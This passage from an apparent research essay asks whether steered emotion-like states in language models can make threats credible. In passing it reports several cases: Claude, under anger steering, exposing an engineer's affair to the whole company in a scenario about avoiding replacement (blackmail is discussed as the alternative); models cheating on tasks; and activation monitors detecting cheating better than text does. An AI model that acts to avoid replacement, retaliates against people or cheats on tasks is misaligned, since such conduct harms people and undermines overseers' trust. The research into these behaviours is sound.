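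Incentives override the effects of these states in some cases but not in others. A large enough payoff could still lead Qwen3-4B to gamble under a fear vector, but hardly ever under prompted fear. Giving up one's own payoff to reject an unfair offer is closer to what a threat requires, and sadness and disgust increased such rejections.

A state that resists incentives doesn't work as a commitment device if the punishment comes whatever the other party does. With strong steering towards anger, Claude told the whole company about Kyle's affair instead of blackmailing him. The anger overrode Claude's interest in avoiding replacement, but Kyle had nothing to gain by giving in because the affair was already exposed.

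These states are hard to detect from the text alone. On the list task, Claude cheated without visible emotion when steered toward "desperate", though steering it away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters. Readings of Gemma's activations predicted its misbehaviour, but the frustration another model detected in its replies did not.

Someone with access to the activations could do better. If we pick one Qwen run with cheating and one without, the run with cheating shows the larger rise in task badness 77% of the time. If the rises in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an observer could classify about 70% of runs correctly, which is above the 60% that made honesty worthwhile in the trust game. But the researchers knew which turns to compare, and a live observer wouldn't. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheats and honest failures looked much the same.

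Few people who deal with a company's model will ever see its activations, and those who do would also have to trust the company not to change them. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, a small amount of training can remove Gemma's frustration under rejection. An operator who could remove a model's anger this way after a threat was made, but before it was due to be carried out, would be no more committed to the threat than if the model had never been angry.
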